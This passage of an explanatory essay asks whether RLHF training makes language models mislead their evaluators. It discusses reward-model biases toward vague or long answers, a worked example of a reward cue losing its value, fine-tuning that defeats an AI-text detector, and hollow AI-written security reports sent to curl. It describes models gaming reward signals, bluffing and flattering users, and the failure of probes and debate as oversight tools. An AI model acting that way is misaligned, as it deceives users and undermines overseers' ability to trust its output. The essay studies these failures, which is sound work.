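A version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that shortening is common in training software, and that withholding the passage simulates real readers, who have no time to check long sources. Simulating such readers is reasonable, but their paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also think the programming result is less affected, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the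 model's limit.

The two sets of results are consistent if the effect of training depends on whether the judge can check the answer. A reward model without access to the story can score an argument only on how it sounds, so training improves how arguments sound. With access to the story, it can reward arguments for being right. A rater who doesn't know why potassium falls also has to judge an answer by how it sounds.

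Chandna and colleagues found that 28% of the answers in their rerun were still wrong. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

### Why a cue stops working

Wen and colleagues link their result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A small calculation shows how this happens to a cue for hollow text.

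RLHF usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best model under that penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term "reward tilt" in analysing how preference data changes a model's behaviour.

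Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer half of the questions it receives. It includes a quotation in 80% of its good answers and 20% of its hollow ones, so 80% of the answers with a quotation are good. The reward model gives extra reward for a quotation, whether or not it supports the answer. Training on this reward doesn't supply the missing knowledge, so the hollow answers stay hollow, but more of them contain quotations.

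| Extra reward for a quotation, divided by β | Good answers with a quotation | Hollow answers with a quotation | Answers with a quotation that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 97% | 65% | 60% |
| 4 | over 99% | 93% | 52% |

In the bottom row, seeing a quotation barely helps a reader judge whether an answer is hollow. An answer without one is still probably hollow, but only 7% of hollow answers lack a quotation, so a reader who relies on that sign will overlook the other 93%.

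Rubrics that name facts avoid this failure. A model can add a quotation or a confident tone without knowing the answer, but it can't reliably say which way potassium moves unless it has that information. Once it states the direction correctly, the trainee has what she needs.

### What reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured which cues reward models respond to. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. The study compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people, using 100 pairs for each feature.

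The reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On lists, the models and people roughly agreed.

Of the five features, vagueness is the closest to hollowness. In one example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The questions for this feature were about language technology, so three of the paper's authors acted as the human experts. They knew what the study was about, which may have made them harder on vague answers than other experts would be.

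The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with real expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model trained on such choices can't easily separate the two. When the rewriting added jargon and little else, people mostly rejected the rewritten answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs that ranked a good answer above a worse one that GPT-4o had made vaguer. The reward models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and their scores on a general test hardly changed. The same method did not reduce their preference for flattery, and it works only on faults that somebody has already identified. The team did not use the retrained reward models to train a new model, so other weaknesses may have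 gone unnoticed.

### Better prose or fewer giveaways

Training can also remove cues without using any ratings. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a detailed description of what the passage should contain. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

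The writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they thought the AI passage was better written. (The figures for prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios.)

| | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also caused Pangram to miss nearly all the passages. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-generated, but this link mostly disappeared afterwards.

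After fine-tuning, the experts slightly preferred the AI's passages. If fine-tuning had only removed the signs that put them off, they should have liked the two kinds of passage about equally. They also agreed with one another more than before (kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67), which suggests they saw a real difference. Clichés don't explain much of the change. Their density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and all three features the team measured accounted for about a quarter. The experts were evidently reacting to other things too, as one would expect of tacit knowledge.

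So the prose probably improved. The experiment provides much less evidence about substance, because the instructions already specified what each passage should contain, and 450 words is too short to show whether a story holds together. Wording is also a large part of what readers want from fiction. A model fine-tuned on the best medical writers might write beautifully about potassium without explaining which way it moves.

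### Security reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to its maintainers, who paid for reports of real flaws until the end of January 2026. The maintainers can find out whether a report is hollow by checking it against the code, but this takes time.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Three or four people reviewed each report, and each person spent half an hour to three hours on it. At those rates, the team spent a combined 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

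*Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026) lists signs that a report was written by AI. Such reports are too polite and too long, and they use perfect English, title-case headings, long dashes, emoji and many bullet points. When maintainers ask a follow-up question, the replies are long and apologetic and tend to go off topic.

Those are mostly matters of style, but Stenberg's example of a bad report also contained what looked like hard evidence, a record of a debugging session in which the program crashed. The crash did not happen, the function in the report did not exist, and the processor's register contents were made up. A record like that used to be a good sign because a person would normally have to trigger the crash to get one.

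The maintainers asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans had little effect because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

AI tools were also finding real flaws by then. In *Daniel's week* for October 17, 2025, Stenberg reported that his team had gone through 809 potential problems from two AI analysis tools and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. In the December 13 issue, he wrote that two of that week's six reports were plainly slop, but that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

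The flood of bad reports ended in the spring of 2026. The table combines figures from *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) with curl's earlier and later records.

| Reports to curl | Real vulnerabilities | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | About 15% | Rare |
| 2025 | About 5% | About 20% AI slop by July |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% | Almost all reports |
| One batch of 45 from Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11%, and another 80% were ordinary bugs | All |

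Stenberg's list failed as a cue because sound reports now have many of the features on it, especially the length. In the quotation example, the cue failed for the opposite reason, because hollow answers began to have it too. A filter built from Stenberg's list in 2025 would now reject reports of real vulnerabilities.

It isn't certain why the reports improved. Curl had stopped paying for them, which probably discouraged people who only wanted money. But when Stenberg asked informally, maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. Curl's rules can't explain the improvement at other projects, so better tools are probably a large part of the reason.

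### Whether better models bluff less

Readers' inability to catch bluffing matters less if models stop doing it. Curl's experience supports the hope that they will, and so does the test with false theorems in the section on proofs, where GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof almost twice as often as GPT-5.4.

Readers can miss fewer mistakes when a model becomes more accurate, even if each mistake is harder to spot. If readers judge 400 answers, half of them wrong, and accept 41.0% of the wrong ones, they miss 82 mistakes. If accuracy rises to 72%, as in Chandna's rerun, 112 answers are wrong. Even if readers then accept 65.1% of those, as in Wen's experiment, they miss 73. Nobody has observed this combination of accuracy and acceptance rate.

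The evidence that bluffing has declined is limited, however, because researchers can count bluffs only on tasks where they can check the answer without relying on a reader's impression, such as by running the code or knowing in advance that a theorem is false. Models also get their clearest training signals on these tasks, so their progress may not carry over to research proposals or open-ended advice, where both training and measurement depend on people's opinions.

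Developers may also miss this kind of problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Flattery that extreme is easy to see, but Wen and colleagues point out that a developer who spot-checks convincing wrong answers can be fooled like any other reader.

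### Relying less on reading

Overseers can ask follow-up questions, as a teacher does with a student who seems to be bluffing. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", although the question contains no new information. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the first one was wrong. A better question for the author of the hollow reply is "What should I do if the potassium is low?", because the answer has to contain something the trainee can use or check.

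At curl, questioning reporters exposed hollow reports, but slowly. One report from December 2023 was in good English and came with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times without finding the reported flaw, then spent part of the day questioning the reporter before closing the case. Reporters often just pasted the questions into a chatbot.

Another option is to check claims against a source. Chandna's rerun suggests that this helps during training, since accuracy rose sharply only when the reward model was given the story. A program could also search the passage for each quotation in an argument. That would catch invented quotations but not selective ones, which need a judge who has read the rest of the passage.

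Models can also criticise one another's work. Wen and colleagues cite mixed results for debate, in which two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. An early study found that debate did not help readers with hard questions, but later studies found that it did. Wen and colleagues add that most research on such assistance has not tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. Model critics may also share the weaknesses of the text they judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues used three language models as judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The models preferred the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split.

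Researchers have also tried to detect flaws with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, probes almost perfectly detected flaws that researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce. On Wen's model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, perhaps because the model did not represent its mistakes as mistakes.

Where tests are possible, they are the most convincing alternative, but Wen's programmers ran tests and were still misled. Their tests were few and simple, and training had favoured programs that pass simple tests. A large, unpredictable set of tests is much harder to pass by accident. Curl runs about 200 automated checks on every proposed change to its code, and people need not look at a change until it passes. In early 2026, when invented security reports were overwhelming the team, Stenberg wrote that proposed code changes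 had not caused the same trouble.

Security reports now often come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, so maintainers can run it instead of deciding whether the description sounds right. But it shows only that something goes wrong, and someone still has to decide whether it matters. Of the 45 findings in the batch from Anthropic's scanner, 41 pointed to real problems, but the maintainers judged only five to be vulnerabilities. One of the others had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.
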